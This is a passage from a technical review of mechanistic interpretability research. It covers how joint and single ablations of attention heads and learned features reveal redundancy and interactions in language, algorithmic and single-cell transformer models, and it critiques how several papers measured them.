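Chen and colleagues matched the connections in ACDC's IOI circuit to the head groups that Wang and colleagues identified. Receivers with OR connections almost always read from several heads of the same group. For example, S-inhibition heads receive OR connections from several induction heads, and backup name movers receive them from several S-inhibition heads. AND connections mostly combine input from different groups, such as when S-inhibition and induction heads both feed a name mover. Additive connections often come from MLPs and tend to span the most layers, while OR connections span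 the fewest.

This is what one would expect if heads in the same group can replace one another. But the evidence comes from reading circuit diagrams for one task and one discovery method, without a comparison against randomly assigned labels. At least one of the AND examples is doubtful. Chen and colleagues report that induction heads need both duplicate token and previous token heads, whereas in the original circuit the duplicate token heads and the induction heads produce the same signal by separate routes. When Aghilar and colleagues tested every subset of ten heads, the duplicate token and previous token heads showed almost no synergy.

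The labels also don't capture the circuit's best-known redundancy, in which backup heads compensate for the loss of name movers. All three name movers have additive connections to the final output, as expected for heads that write directly to it. Cutting only the connection from a name mover to the output doesn't trigger the backups, because they still read that name mover's normal activation. The backups compensate because they normally receive a suppressing signal, and none of the three gates describes a sender that suppresses its receiver.

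### How cut-offs and circuit sizes affect the labels

Effects vary in size, so the classification depends on the cut-off for including a connection in a circuit. Suppose that removing either of two connections lowers the logit difference by 1.2 and removing both lowers it by 4. Restoring either one alone then recovers 2.8, and the interaction is +1.6 whatever the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1, both connections appear in both the noising and denoising circuits, and the rule calls them additive. With a cut-off of 2, they appear only in the denoising circuit, and the rule calls them OR. With a cut-off of 3, they appear in neither circuit.

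The labels also depend on the relative size of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is too small, it omits additive connections that the noising circuit includes, and the rule mislabels them as AND. If it is too large, the rule mislabels additive connections as OR. Chen and colleagues looked for the sizes at which the labelled connections behaved most like ideal gates. They found that the best noising circuits were only 3% to 12% larger than the denoising ones, so they assumed equal sizes.

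This assumption has an odd consequence. Two circuits of equal size must each contain the same number of connections that the other lacks, so there will be as many AND labels as OR labels whatever the network is doing. The reported counts for the combined IOI circuits of 1,000 connections are not equal:

| Method | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 259 | 429 | 312 |
| EAP | 321 | 246 | 433 |
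| Edge Pruning | 222 | 173 | 605 |

For ACDC, these counts imply a denoising circuit about 30% larger than the noising one. The additive share ranges from 31% to 61% across discovery methods for the same model, task and circuit size. Chen and colleagues explain that Edge Pruning favours connections with large individual effects over gates that share an effect among several connections. The proportions therefore mainly reflect the discovery method and can't show how much of GPT-2 small's mechanism is redundant.

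Later work has adopted the labels anyway. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses them to study training after pretraining, and *CLUE* (2025) uses them for unlearning. *CLUE* treats additive connections as OR in the circuit to be forgotten and as AND in the circuit to be retained. This seems cautious, since stopping an OR gate requires removing all its connections and preserving an AND gate requires keeping them all. It also makes it less important to distinguish additive connections from the other two types.

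### What a pairwise test adds

Each label describes one connection and doesn't show which others it combines with. If a receiver has four OR connections, any one of them may be able to replace the other three, or they may form two separate pairs. Chen and colleagues define each gate as applying one rule to all its senders, but a receiver could respond to A3 alone or to A1 and A2 together. When connections are patched one at a time, noising finds none of these three and denoising finds only A3. A1 and A2 get no label, although together they can drive the receiver without A3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for XOR.

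Measuring a pair in all four states shows which components interact and how strongly, although different relationships can still produce an interaction of the same sign. Interactions in the same category can also vary greatly in size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured negative interactions between S-inhibition and earlier heads that would all suggest an AND label but range from −0.004 to −0.503.

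The labels could make such a test practical by reducing the number of pairs to patch. A receiver with ten labelled connections has only 45 pairs, which take 56 runs per prompt, including the unpatched run and the ten single patches. Including the OR connections from the denoising circuit would add many of the substitutes that a noising screen discards.

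## Searching over larger sets of components

Labelling connections can narrow down which pairs to test, but many mechanisms involve more than two components. GPT-2 small has over 10²⁴ sets of 20 heads, so a search has to use the results of earlier patches to choose which sets to try next. JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in *Slaying the Hydra*, does this and, unlike conditional co-ablation, doesn't need a known primary set.

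### How JuntaLearner chooses sets

JuntaLearner gives every head an inclusion score, which starts at zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random noise to every score and keeping the k highest.
2. Noise each set as a whole, using the same prompt pairs for all of them, and measure the loss in logit difference.
3. Raise the scores of heads whose inclusion increases the loss, and lower the scores of heads whose inclusion reduces it.

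A head is either in a set or out of it, so the loss has no exact gradient with respect to the scores. JuntaLearner replaces the sampling of heads with a smooth approximation, which lets it update every score at once.

The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, and from 142 to 7 in five stages for Llama-3.1-8B. Each stage but the last ends when the top-scoring heads stop changing or when it reaches its step limit. The final ranking sums each head's gradients over the whole run, with a cap on each step's contribution. The scores themselves would make a poor ranking because training rescales each head's updates, which discards information about the size of the head's effect.

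The earlier example of an OR pair, A and B, with an independent head, C, shows why the search starts with large sets. Noising A and B together loses 4, and noising either of them with C loses 1. The average loss is therefore 2.5 for pairs containing A, 2.5 for pairs containing B, and 1 for pairs containing C. Training on pairs favours A and B, whereas training on single heads favours C because noising A or B alone loses nothing.

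The example also shows a limit of JuntaLearner, which produces one ranking and takes the top of that list as its circuit at any size. The most damaging single head is C, but the most damaging pair is A and B, so no single ranking is best at both sizes. This may matter little in practice. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that two methods that train a separate set for each size still found nearly nested sets, although those methods looked for heads that preserve a behaviour rather than heads whose removal destroys it.

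### Holding later heads in place

Patching large sets exposes a backup only when the backup and its primary head are in the same set. Witness pinning deals with backups outside the set. The experimenter noises a set M while holding some later heads W, called witnesses, at their clean values:

E(M; W) = Y(∅) − Y(M noised, W held clean)

All other components recompute as usual. In the earlier example of a partial backup, the primary head contributes 4, but noising it alone loses only 1.2. With the backup held at its clean output of zero, the same patch loses the full 4. Gong and colleagues' freezing test uses the same operation, but they had to choose which heads to freeze.

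The term "witness" comes from Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation, which handles preemption by holding some facts fixed. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw again. Researchers rarely know which heads to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over randomly chosen witnesses. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a related score is positive for everything that Halpern's definition counts as a cause. JuntaLearner has no such guarantee, because it searches for sets with a high average instead of estimating the average for each head.

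In the IOI circuit, pinning reverses the order of the two groups that copy the name:

| Group | Ordinary noising | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The backups' score changes fairly little, while the name movers' score rises eightfold because the later heads can no longer compensate for their loss.

Pinning doesn't expose every kind of redundancy. If OR heads A and B are both always active, noising one doesn't change the other's output. Holding B at its clean value while noising A is then the same as noising A alone, and the loss is still 0, so finding out what the heads do requires patching both.

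Pinning too many heads also hides real effects. If all later heads keep their clean values, only a head's direct effect remains, roughly as in Wang and colleagues' path patching. The S-inhibition heads, which work by redirecting the name movers' attention, would then seem to do almost nothing.

### Measuring what a set does

Vaidyanathan and colleagues score a set C in three ways. Y lists the noised heads, as before, and "all" means every head in the model.

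retention = [Y(all except C) − Y(all)] / [Y(∅) − Y(all)]

destruction = [Y(∅) − Y(C)] / [Y(∅) − Y(all)]

Retention ("faithfulness" in the paper) is the share of performance that remains when only the set is left. Destruction ("kill") is the share lost when the set is noised. Both are measured as fractions of the effect of noising every head. The third measure, specificity ("net"), is the set's destruction on the target task, capped at 1, minus its average destruction on other tasks. Improving another task does not raise the score.

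A ranking gives a set of every size, so they average each measure over set sizes on a logarithmic scale. For destruction and specificity the sizes run from 1 to about 25 heads, so sets of five heads or fewer determine more than half of the score. A destruction score of 0.65 is an average over these sets and doesn't mean that a particular circuit destroys 65% of the behaviour. The weighting suits the aim of finding small circuits, but redundancy has little effect on the score because the name movers and their backups alone come to 11 heads.

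### A small margin over single-head patching

The experiments tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated word sequences, and keeping track of which object is in which box. The table shows averages over the 15 combinations of model and task, except in the last column, which shows the lowest specificity among them. "Signed" rankings put the heads whose removal does the most harm first, while rankings by size put the heads whose removal has the largest effect first, whether it helps or harms.

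| Ranking | Destruction | Retention | Specificity | Lowest specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Single-head noising, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Single-head noising, by size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

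With one setting per model, JuntaLearner outperforms signed single-head noising by at most 0.01. Accounting for the sign improves the single-head ranking far more, by 0.07 to 0.09 on every measure.

Tuning for each task raises the margin over signed noising to 0.03 for destruction, 0.02 for retention and 0.07 for specificity. These margins are probably too favourable. For each model and task, the tuned score is the best of 24 to 76 configurations, chosen by the same score the table reports, whereas single-head noising is tried in only one. The winning configuration can also differ between measures, so a single ranking may not achieve all three tuned scores. Even the per-model settings were chosen by comparing configurations on these tasks.

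A separate test on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) avoids most of this selection. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran JuntaLearner once, without tuning, on 12 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner outscored exact single-component noising on all three measures. This is better evidence that the method has an advantage, though it comes from one random seed per combination.

They fitted a statistical model to the results of all 572 trained configurations to find out which parts of the method help. The advantage of shrinking sets over single heads held for every measure in every model. Starting from larger sets further improved destruction and specificity but slightly reduced retention. None of these differences was larger than 0.9 standard deviations of its uncertainty, so their directions are only weak evidence that joint patches contain useful information.

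None of the three per-model settings uses pinning. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama by about half a standard deviation each. On Qwen3, it raised specificity by 0.7 standard deviations but lowered destruction by 1.8 and retention by 2.5. However, the most specific configuration for each of Qwen3's five tasks used pinning. The paper tentatively attributes this to backup heads that serve several tasks.

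Pinning corrects the order of the IOI heads but doesn't improve the scores. One likely reason is that all the other heads can compensate when the scores are measured. A ranking trained with compensation blocked should put the three name movers near the top, but removing them lowered the model's logit difference by only 5% in the original IOI experiment. Destroying the behaviour requires also removing the backup name movers, or removing the earlier heads that both groups rely on.

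JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for noising every head separately. Single-head noising needs one run per head for each prompt pair, whereas the compute JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of training steps, not the number of heads. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than single-head noising. These times exclude the search for good settings, which covered 158 configurations on Llama.

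### Training on the heads that remain

Matryoshka Attribution also learns a ranking from sets, but it patches the heads outside the set. At each training step, Arora and colleagues pick a random k, keep roughly the top k components active, and replace the rest with their corrupted values. They then adjust the ranking to preserve the original answer.

Each method does best at what it is trained to do. Matryoshka Attribution beat JuntaLearner's per-model settings on retention in eight of the 15 combinations, while JuntaLearner won on destruction in 12 and on specificity in 13. These results fit Chen and colleagues' argument that the smallest set that preserves a behaviour can differ from the smallest set whose removal destroys it.

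On MIB's own measure of retention, the connection-level version of Matryoshka Attribution averaged 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The intact model scores 1 on this scale, so most of that lead must come from circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out heads that suppress the right answer, such as the negative name movers. On a version of the measure that penalises departures in either direction, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report totals over the 12 combinations of 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for Matryoshka Attribution's published component-level circuits. Arora and colleagues themselves point out that MIB's measure has no upper limit and gives little weight to small circuits.

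### Sets in which any ten heads will do

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, searched for a "minimum sufficient head circuit", the smallest set of heads such that restoring any K of them, with the others in the set removed, brings performance above a threshold. The earlier two-out-of-three example is such a set with K = 2. Patching a single head does not reveal it, whether the patch removes the head or restores it.

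Taken literally, the condition is too easy to meet. Any set of exactly K heads satisfies it, because restoring all K restores the whole model. The model must also fail without the set, a property that Chowdhary and colleagues list but leave out of the formula. For sets of more than K heads, the condition also excludes any head that the task requires, because some choice of K heads would omit it.

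The search first removes all the heads in each window of five neighbouring layers and takes its candidates from the quarter of layers where removal does the most damage. It then removes all the candidates and restores random halves of them, testing ten halves per round. If the worst half falls below the threshold, the search discards every head in it. Otherwise it tries smaller subsets, until it reaches size K. This is fast but crude, because a half can fail when a useful head lacks its partner, and the search then discards the useful head too. The written description requires subsets of size K to pass, but the printed algorithm stops before testing them.

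Chowdhary and colleagues ran the search 20 times per task on Gemma-9B, with K = 10. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, whether an equation was correct, and whether a short word problem had the right answer. They measured performance by how well a simple classifier could separate right from wrong examples using the model's final layer. The heads chosen for grammar were mostly in layers 0 to 6, those for word problems were mostly in layers 0 to 3 and 11 to 20, and those for equations were spread throughout the network. A few heads, which they call "super-heads", appeared in nearly every run for grammar or equations. Different tasks shared very few of their most frequently chosen heads.

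The heads varied between runs. Chowdhary and colleagues suggest that each task may have several equivalent circuits, but noise could also produce this variation. For word problems, the classifier's accuracy was 77% with the intact model and 56% without the candidate layers. A subset had to recover only a quarter of the difference to pass, so the threshold was about 61%. With 100 examples or fewer in each run, the standard error is at least about five percentage points, which is roughly the gap between recovering nothing and passing.

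In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) found similar variation with a different method. They gave every head in four Llama 3 models a gate that scales its output, and trained all the gates together to predict the task's text. They then pushed the gates towards zero to see which heads stayed on, and repeated the whole process with ten random seeds. For grammar tasks, at most 1.5% of heads stayed on in every run, but at least 68% stayed on in one or more runs. For mathematics, 18% to 38% stayed on in every run.

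If several heads can do the same job, each run may keep a different one, much as ACDC keeps an arbitrary member of an OR pair. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient circuits with little overlap. They used a cut-off of 0.5 to count a gate as on, so heads with gates near that value would also switch categories between runs. Either way, one successful search doesn't show that the heads it leaves out are unimportant.

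### Interactions inside a high-scoring set

Noising a set of components can do great damage even if its members don't interact. For example, the additive and OR pairs from the first section would get the same destruction score. Comparing destruction with retention shows how the set interacts with the rest of the model, as it did for the 26 IOI heads, but not how its members interact with each other. Measuring that also requires noising each member separately. For ten heads, this takes 12 runs per prompt, including the joint and unpatched runs, and it gives the total interaction but not which heads produce it.

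Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, show that a search can find heads important to a task without modelling interactions between them. They set random groups of heads to zero, measured the model's accuracy, and fitted an additive model in which each head has one fixed effect and interactions count as noise. Removing the top five heads lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 60 percentage points, but lowered its average on general benchmarks by only 1 point.

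They also compared this method with two searches that remove one head at a time. A single-head ranking measures every head once in the intact model. A greedy search removes the most damaging head, measures all the others again, and repeats. These are the losses in Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, after removing the five heads that each method chose:

| Method | Evaluations | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
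|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Single-head ranking | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Random groups, additive fit | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

If the effects were exactly additive, the greedy search and the single-head ranking would choose the same heads. The greedy search lowered accuracy more on all four tasks, so the effect of removing a head must depend on which others are already removed. Some of this dependence may come from measuring accuracy instead of logits.

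The additive fit nearly matches the greedy search on swearing even though it has no interaction terms. Its data come from groups of heads, so each head's estimated effect is an average over many combinations of missing heads. A backup head can score well because its primary is among the missing heads in some of those combinations. Good results from an additive fit to group data therefore don't show that the heads act independently.

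In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for 35 points of the loss on mathematics. Earlier research that Bair and colleagues cite found that one head tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The two heads may well depend on each other, since addition needs both numbers, but their joint effect alone isn't enough to confirm this.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) add the missing interaction terms. They took three layers (96 heads) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a time and measured accuracy on history questions with each of 5,000 random subsets of those heads active. They then trained decision trees to predict accuracy from the subset and extracted the interactions from the trees. With the same number of heads kept, sets chosen this way preserved more accuracy on new questions than sets chosen with an additive fit. Interactions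 between heads in the same layer made up a much larger share of the fitted effects in the later layers.

However, the experiment's design could create interactions within a layer. After removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining ones to compensate. Suppose a layer has two heads that each contribute 1. The output is 2 when both are active, and still 2 when only one is, because the scaling doubles its contribution. Two additive heads then look like an OR pair. They scaled heads in both early and late layers, so the scaling alone doesn't explain the increase with depth, but it makes the size of the interactions hard to interpret.

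On mathematics problems, Bair and colleagues found that their additive method did about as much damage with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500 (41.1 and 41.9 points). They conclude that finding important heads doesn't require modelling interactions. ProxySPEX was at a disadvantage because it had only a tenth of its original number of evaluations, although it also had only 96 heads to search instead of 1,024. The test measured only damage, so it can't show whether the interactions that ProxySPEX estimates are correct. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their decision trees work best when a large interaction comes with smaller ones among the same components. A three-way XOR has no smaller interactions, so the trees could miss it even with thousands of joint patches.

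## Joint ablation in algorithmic and biological transformers

Two studies from 2026 compared joint and single ablations in transformers that don't process language. They got opposite results, but both describe theirs as redundancy. In small models that sort numbers, removing several components together did far more damage than expected from the single ablations. In a model of gene activity, joint effects were smaller than the sum of the single ones.

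### Gradient scores in models that sort and reverse lists

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to either reverse or sort a list of numbers. Each layer has four heads and one MLP, so each model has 20 components. The training lists had three to seven numbers, and the test lists had eight to eleven. For each model, Ye chose a test length at which the model got between 20% and 75% of the lists entirely right. Training from different random seeds gave nine usable models for reversal and ten for sorting.

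The study tests a common shortcut, which is to judge a component's importance from gradients. Ye's gradient score measures how strongly the model's error responds to small changes in a component's weights, not in its activations as with EAP. Ye ranked the components by this score and by the accuracy lost when each was ablated alone, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings:

| Task | Mean ablation | Lowest and highest seed | Zero ablation |
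|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.59, 0.82 | 0.73 ± 0.07 |
| Sorting | 0.27 ± 0.24 | −0.18, 0.64 | 0.34 ± 0.22 |

The ± values are standard deviations across seeds. On sorting, the gradient score therefore predicts the effect of single ablations poorly on average, and not at all in some models.

Ye calls a component a "Gradient Bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by single ablation, and a "Hidden Hero" if it ranks at least six places lower. In the ten sorting models, 21 of the 35 Bloat heads were in the second layer (layer 1), and 17 of the 31 Hero heads were in the last layer.

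### How much more damage the joint ablation did

Ablating a single Bloat in the sorting models lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye divides the second figure by the first and concludes that the joint damage was 14 times what the individual results predict.

But 3.1 points is the average loss from removing one component, and the additive prediction is the sum of the losses for all the components removed. The paper doesn't state how many were removed. Its counts imply three or four Bloat heads per model, which would make the prediction about 11 points and the ratio about 4. Any MLPs among the Bloats would lower the ratio further. The result is still superadditive on average, since the individual losses would add up to 43.8 points only if each joint ablation had removed about 14 of the 20 components.

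The average also hides large differences between models. The joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points, with a standard deviation of about 22. These are five of the ten sorting models:

| Seed | Intact accuracy | Average single loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 78% | 9.0 | 14 |
| 456 | 65% | 9.5 | 41 |
| 3030 | 72% | −1.3 | 10 |
| 4040 | 73% | −0.5 | 73 |
| 6060 | 72% | 2.7 | 72 |

In the last two models, removing the Bloats left no correct answers. With seed 42, the joint loss is less than twice the average single loss, so the effect is subadditive. With seed 456, the joint loss is not far above three or four times the average single loss.

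The way Ye chose the components also favours a superadditive result, because a component counts as a Bloat partly for having a small single effect. Some of those effects may be small by chance. The accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test lists per model, so a loss of one to three points is only a few lists. Selection can't explain a joint loss of 44 points, but a comparison with other sets of the same size would help to interpret it. The nearest thing in the paper is a test that removed the top two components of each kind:

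| Task | Two Bloats removed | Two Heroes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | −10.1 ± 10.4 | −36.4 ± 22.8 |
| Sorting | −25.4 ± 23.2 | −13.9 ± 9.4 |

Ye presents the results as a failure of gradients, which "overvalue" the Bloats. This fits reversal, where removing the Heroes did more damage. On sorting, the results look more like a failure of single ablation, which ranked the Bloats low. The gradient score ranked them high, and joint ablation then showed that the models depend on them. The correlation of 0.27 uses single ablation as the ground truth, even though single ablation misses heads that can substitute for one another. However, the gradient score may have ranked the Bloats correctly for the wrong reason. Gradients for heads in layer 1 averaged 3.3 times as large as those in layer 3, so a head's position may explain much of its score.

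Ye hypothesizes that the Bloats form a redundant circuit in which each component compensates for the loss of another. Accuracy can't confirm this because, like probability, it can make additive effects on the logits look redundant. If the right number leads its closest rival by 3 logits and each of four heads adds 1 to that lead, removing one head leaves the answer right, while removing all four makes it wrong. The experiment shows that most of these models stay accurate when the Bloats are removed one at a time but not when they are removed together. Repeating it with logits instead of accuracy would show whether the Bloats compensate for one another.

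### Learned features in a model of cells

The biological experiments ablated learned features instead of attention heads in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on Geneformer's activations, rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature. The autoencoders had 4,608 features per layer, with at most 32 active at once, and many correspond to a known biological process, such as cell division.

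*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes a method for tracing the effect of a single autoencoder feature. The experimenter sets the feature to zero, converts the result back into an activation, and adds only the resulting difference to the original activation, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't count as an effect. The experimenter then runs the rest of the model as usual and measures how much the features in later layers change.

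A second paper by the same researcher, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, extends this to joint ablations. For three features, it defines the ratio

R(ABC) = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where d is the average change in a later feature, divided by a standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means that the effects add up, a ratio above 1 is superadditive, and a ratio below 1 is subadditive. The ratio for pairs works the same way.

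For 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway, the paper reports a median ratio of 0.74 and no superadditive effects. It credits these results to the companion study, but in that study Kendiukhov describes only single ablations and lists pairwise ablation as unexplored. The pair results are therefore available only as this summary, without figures for each pair.

The triplets are better documented. Each combines features from layers 0, 5 and 11, and the targets are features in the last layer, 17. The experiment ran all seven ablations on 200 cells from a leukaemia cell line.

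| Pathway | Triplets | Average pair ratio | Three-way ratio | Superadditive targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesicle transport | 3 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.59–0.62 | 0 |
| Cell division | 2 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Metabolism | 2 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.55–0.67 | 3 |
| DNA damage and cell division | 1 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 4 |

Of 5,000 measurements on target features, 4,703 were subadditive, 290 additive and 7 superadditive. The only triplet that crossed pathways produced four of the seven superadditive measurements.

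The ratio falls from about 0.75 for pairs to 0.59 for triplets, a smaller drop than the pair interactions alone would predict. The paper concludes from this drop that redundancy "deepens" as more features are removed, but an expansion into single, pair and three-way terms doesn't support that. If each single effect is 1, a pair ratio of 0.75 means a joint effect of 1.5 and an interaction of −0.5. Three single effects and three such interactions predict a joint effect of 1.5 for the triplet, or a ratio of 0.50. The reported ratio of 0.59 corresponds to a joint effect of about 1.8, so the three-way term is positive, at about 0.3, and reduces the overlap.

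The paper also reports that removing the third feature adds little once the first two are gone, with medians from 0.006 to 0.184. This small added effect is evidence of overlap only if the third feature has a larger effect when removed alone, and the paper doesn't report the effect of removing it alone.

### Additive effects can produce the same ratios

A more serious problem is that dividing by a standard deviation can push the ratio below 1 even when effects add exactly. Suppose that ablating A lowers a target by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across cells, and that ablating B does the same independently. Each has a d of size 1. If the effects add exactly in every cell, ablating both lowers the target by 2 on average, but the standard deviation rises only to √2. The joint d is therefore 2/√2 = 1.41, and the ratio is 1.41/2 = 0.71. For three such features, the ratio is 0.58.

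These figures are very close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, although the effects in the example don't interact. Independent additive effects can never give a ratio above 1 under this formula, so the near-absence of superadditive results is also weak evidence.

The objection depends on which standard deviation the experiment used. Kendiukhov calls it "pooled", which could mean the spread of the target's activity with and without the ablation. In that case, the ratio would be a reasonable test of additivity. But the paper's procedure stores only the mean and variance of the changes, which suggests that it used the standard deviation of the changes and that the objection applies. Calculating the interaction in each cell from the changes themselves, without dividing by a standard deviation, would avoid the problem.

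### Parts that replace each other and parts that overlap

Even if the ratios are correct, they describe a different relationship from the one in the sorting models. Two identical thermometers in a room are redundant in the everyday sense, because the reading is lost only if both fail. A thermometer and its signal cable are not redundant in this sense, since the reading is lost if either one fails, and losing the other as well has no further effect.

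Overlap can also come from a limit on how far a quantity can fall. Suppose two parts each contribute 6 to a feature that switches on above a threshold of 4, so its activity is 8. Removing one part leaves 2, and removing both leaves 0, because the activity can't be negative.

| Arrangement | First removed | Second removed | Both removed | Interaction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thermometers | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | None (the sum is zero) |
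| Thermometer and cable | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Two inputs, floor at zero | 6 | 6 | 8 | −4 | 0.67 |

Ye and the ten-head IOI study use "redundancy" for the first arrangement, in which the loss is superadditive. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* uses it for a subadditive loss, as in the other two arrangements.

The opposite usage may come from information theory, which measures the gain from knowing something. *Limits on Inferring T-cell Specificity from Partial Information* (2024), a study of immune receptors, calls a feature fully redundant if it adds no information once another feature is known. It calls two features synergistic if together they provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone. By this definition, the two thermometers are redundant, because reading the second adds no information. But subadditive gains correspond to superadditive losses, as with the heads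 kept in the ten-head study, so equating "subadditive" with "redundant" gives the wrong answer for ablations.

This affects two of the biological paper's conclusions. The first is that each feature carries a redundant copy of its pathway's information. If one copy could replace another, removing a single feature would do little and removing all three would do much more, so the three-way ratio would be above 1. The second is that the model contains no AND gates, which need several features at once. Removing any one feature from such a gate does all the damage, so the ratio would be 1/3. The lack of superadditive effects is therefore evidence against features that can replace each other, but not against AND gates.

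If the subadditivity is real, a likely explanation is that the later features in each triplet depend on the earlier ones, since the features come from successive layers and mostly belong to the same pathway. The single ablations support this. In 80.1% of the 52,116 links that Kendiukhov traced in Geneformer, ablating the earlier feature lowered the later one. For example, removing a DNA damage feature in layer 0 strongly lowered another in layer 5, and removing either lowered a cell division feature in layer 17. Kendiukhov concluded from the single ablations that the features mostly carry necessary rather than redundant information, which fits a subadditive loss better than the later paper's title does. The floor at zero could also contribute, since a target feature can't fall further once it is inactive.

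### Small models and selected features

Ye argues that gradient scores should work best on simple algorithmic tasks, so their failure on sorting suggests they would fail worse in language models. This is plausible but untested, and Ye lists replication in GPT-2 or Llama as future work. The study compares single and joint losses only on sorting. The test lists were also longer than any in training, so the result concerns components that help a model generalise to longer lists, in models that were already making many mistakes.

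Substitution is not limited to toy models. GPT-2 small has backup heads, and the results of Nam and colleagues suggest that substitution also occurs in larger language models. Neither case shows that substitutes tend to have high gradient scores or sit in early layers, and GPT-2 small's IOI backup heads are all in its last three layers.

The 5,000 biological measurements come from only eight triplets in one model and one cell line. Choosing features that share a pathway makes overlap more likely, and one cross-pathway triplet is too few for a comparison. It also excludes features with no known biological role, which make up nearly half of the active features in layer 5 and eight of its 20 most connected ones. Results might differ in scGPT, another single-cell model. Ablating an earlier feature there lowered the later one in only 65.5% of links, so ablation seems to release other features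 from suppression more often in that model.

The results for features may not apply to heads either. Kendiukhov cites earlier work in which ablating attention heads and MLP layers in single-cell models had no effect on behaviour, and infers that features are the natural unit of computation. But if that work ablated heads one at a time, it would also have found no effect if the heads can replace one another. Testing this would require ablating them together.

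## How prompts and replacement values change the measured interaction

The sorting models and Geneformer gave opposite results, but the two studies also used different replacement values and output measures. Those choices and the choice of prompts can change the measured interaction even within one model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived a formula for J, a head's interaction with the rest of the model, and it shows where each choice enters.

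### Distance and curvature

Let δ_M be the change in the head's output between the corrupted and clean prompts, and δ_B the change in its bypass, the other terms in the residual stream at that layer. Both are vectors. The later layers and the output measure together make up one function of the stream. If that function is smooth,

J(M) = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H is the matrix of the function's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. The noising effect adds up the function's slope as the head's output moves from its corrupted to its clean value, with the bypass clean. The denoising effect does the same with the bypass corrupted. J is the difference between the two, so it depends on how much the slope changes as the bypass moves, which is what a second derivative measures. It follows that

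size of J(M) ≤ length of δ_M × length of δ_B × largest curvature in the parallelogram

Suppose the output is 4z + z², where z is the sum of the head's output and its bypass, and both rise from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. The noising effect is 7, the denoising effect is 5, and the interaction J, which is their difference, is 2. If both rise only to 0.1, the effects are 0.43 and 0.41, and J is 0.02. Making the changes ten times smaller makes the interaction a hundred times smaller, so the two effects nearly agree.

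The prompts determine both distances, and the replacement value determines how far the patch moves the head's output. The output measure also adds curvature, for example when it converts logits to probabilities. The bound only limits how large the interaction can be, so distant prompts can still give no interaction if the later layers respond linearly to the change.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested how distance affects J in six IOI heads by moving each head's patched activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The size of J grew roughly linearly, as the formula predicts when the head's distance changes, the bypass's distance stays fixed and the curvature is fairly even.

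The same derivation applies to two heads in one layer if the second head's change replaces δ_B. The 8.1-logit interaction in the forum experiment must therefore come from curvature after layer 12. For heads in different layers, the formula needs more terms because patching the earlier head also changes the later head's output.

### Close and distant prompts

If close prompts produce small interactions, noising and denoising should rank the heads in nearly the same order. These are the rank correlations over all 144 heads of GPT-2 small:

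| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names | 0.509 |

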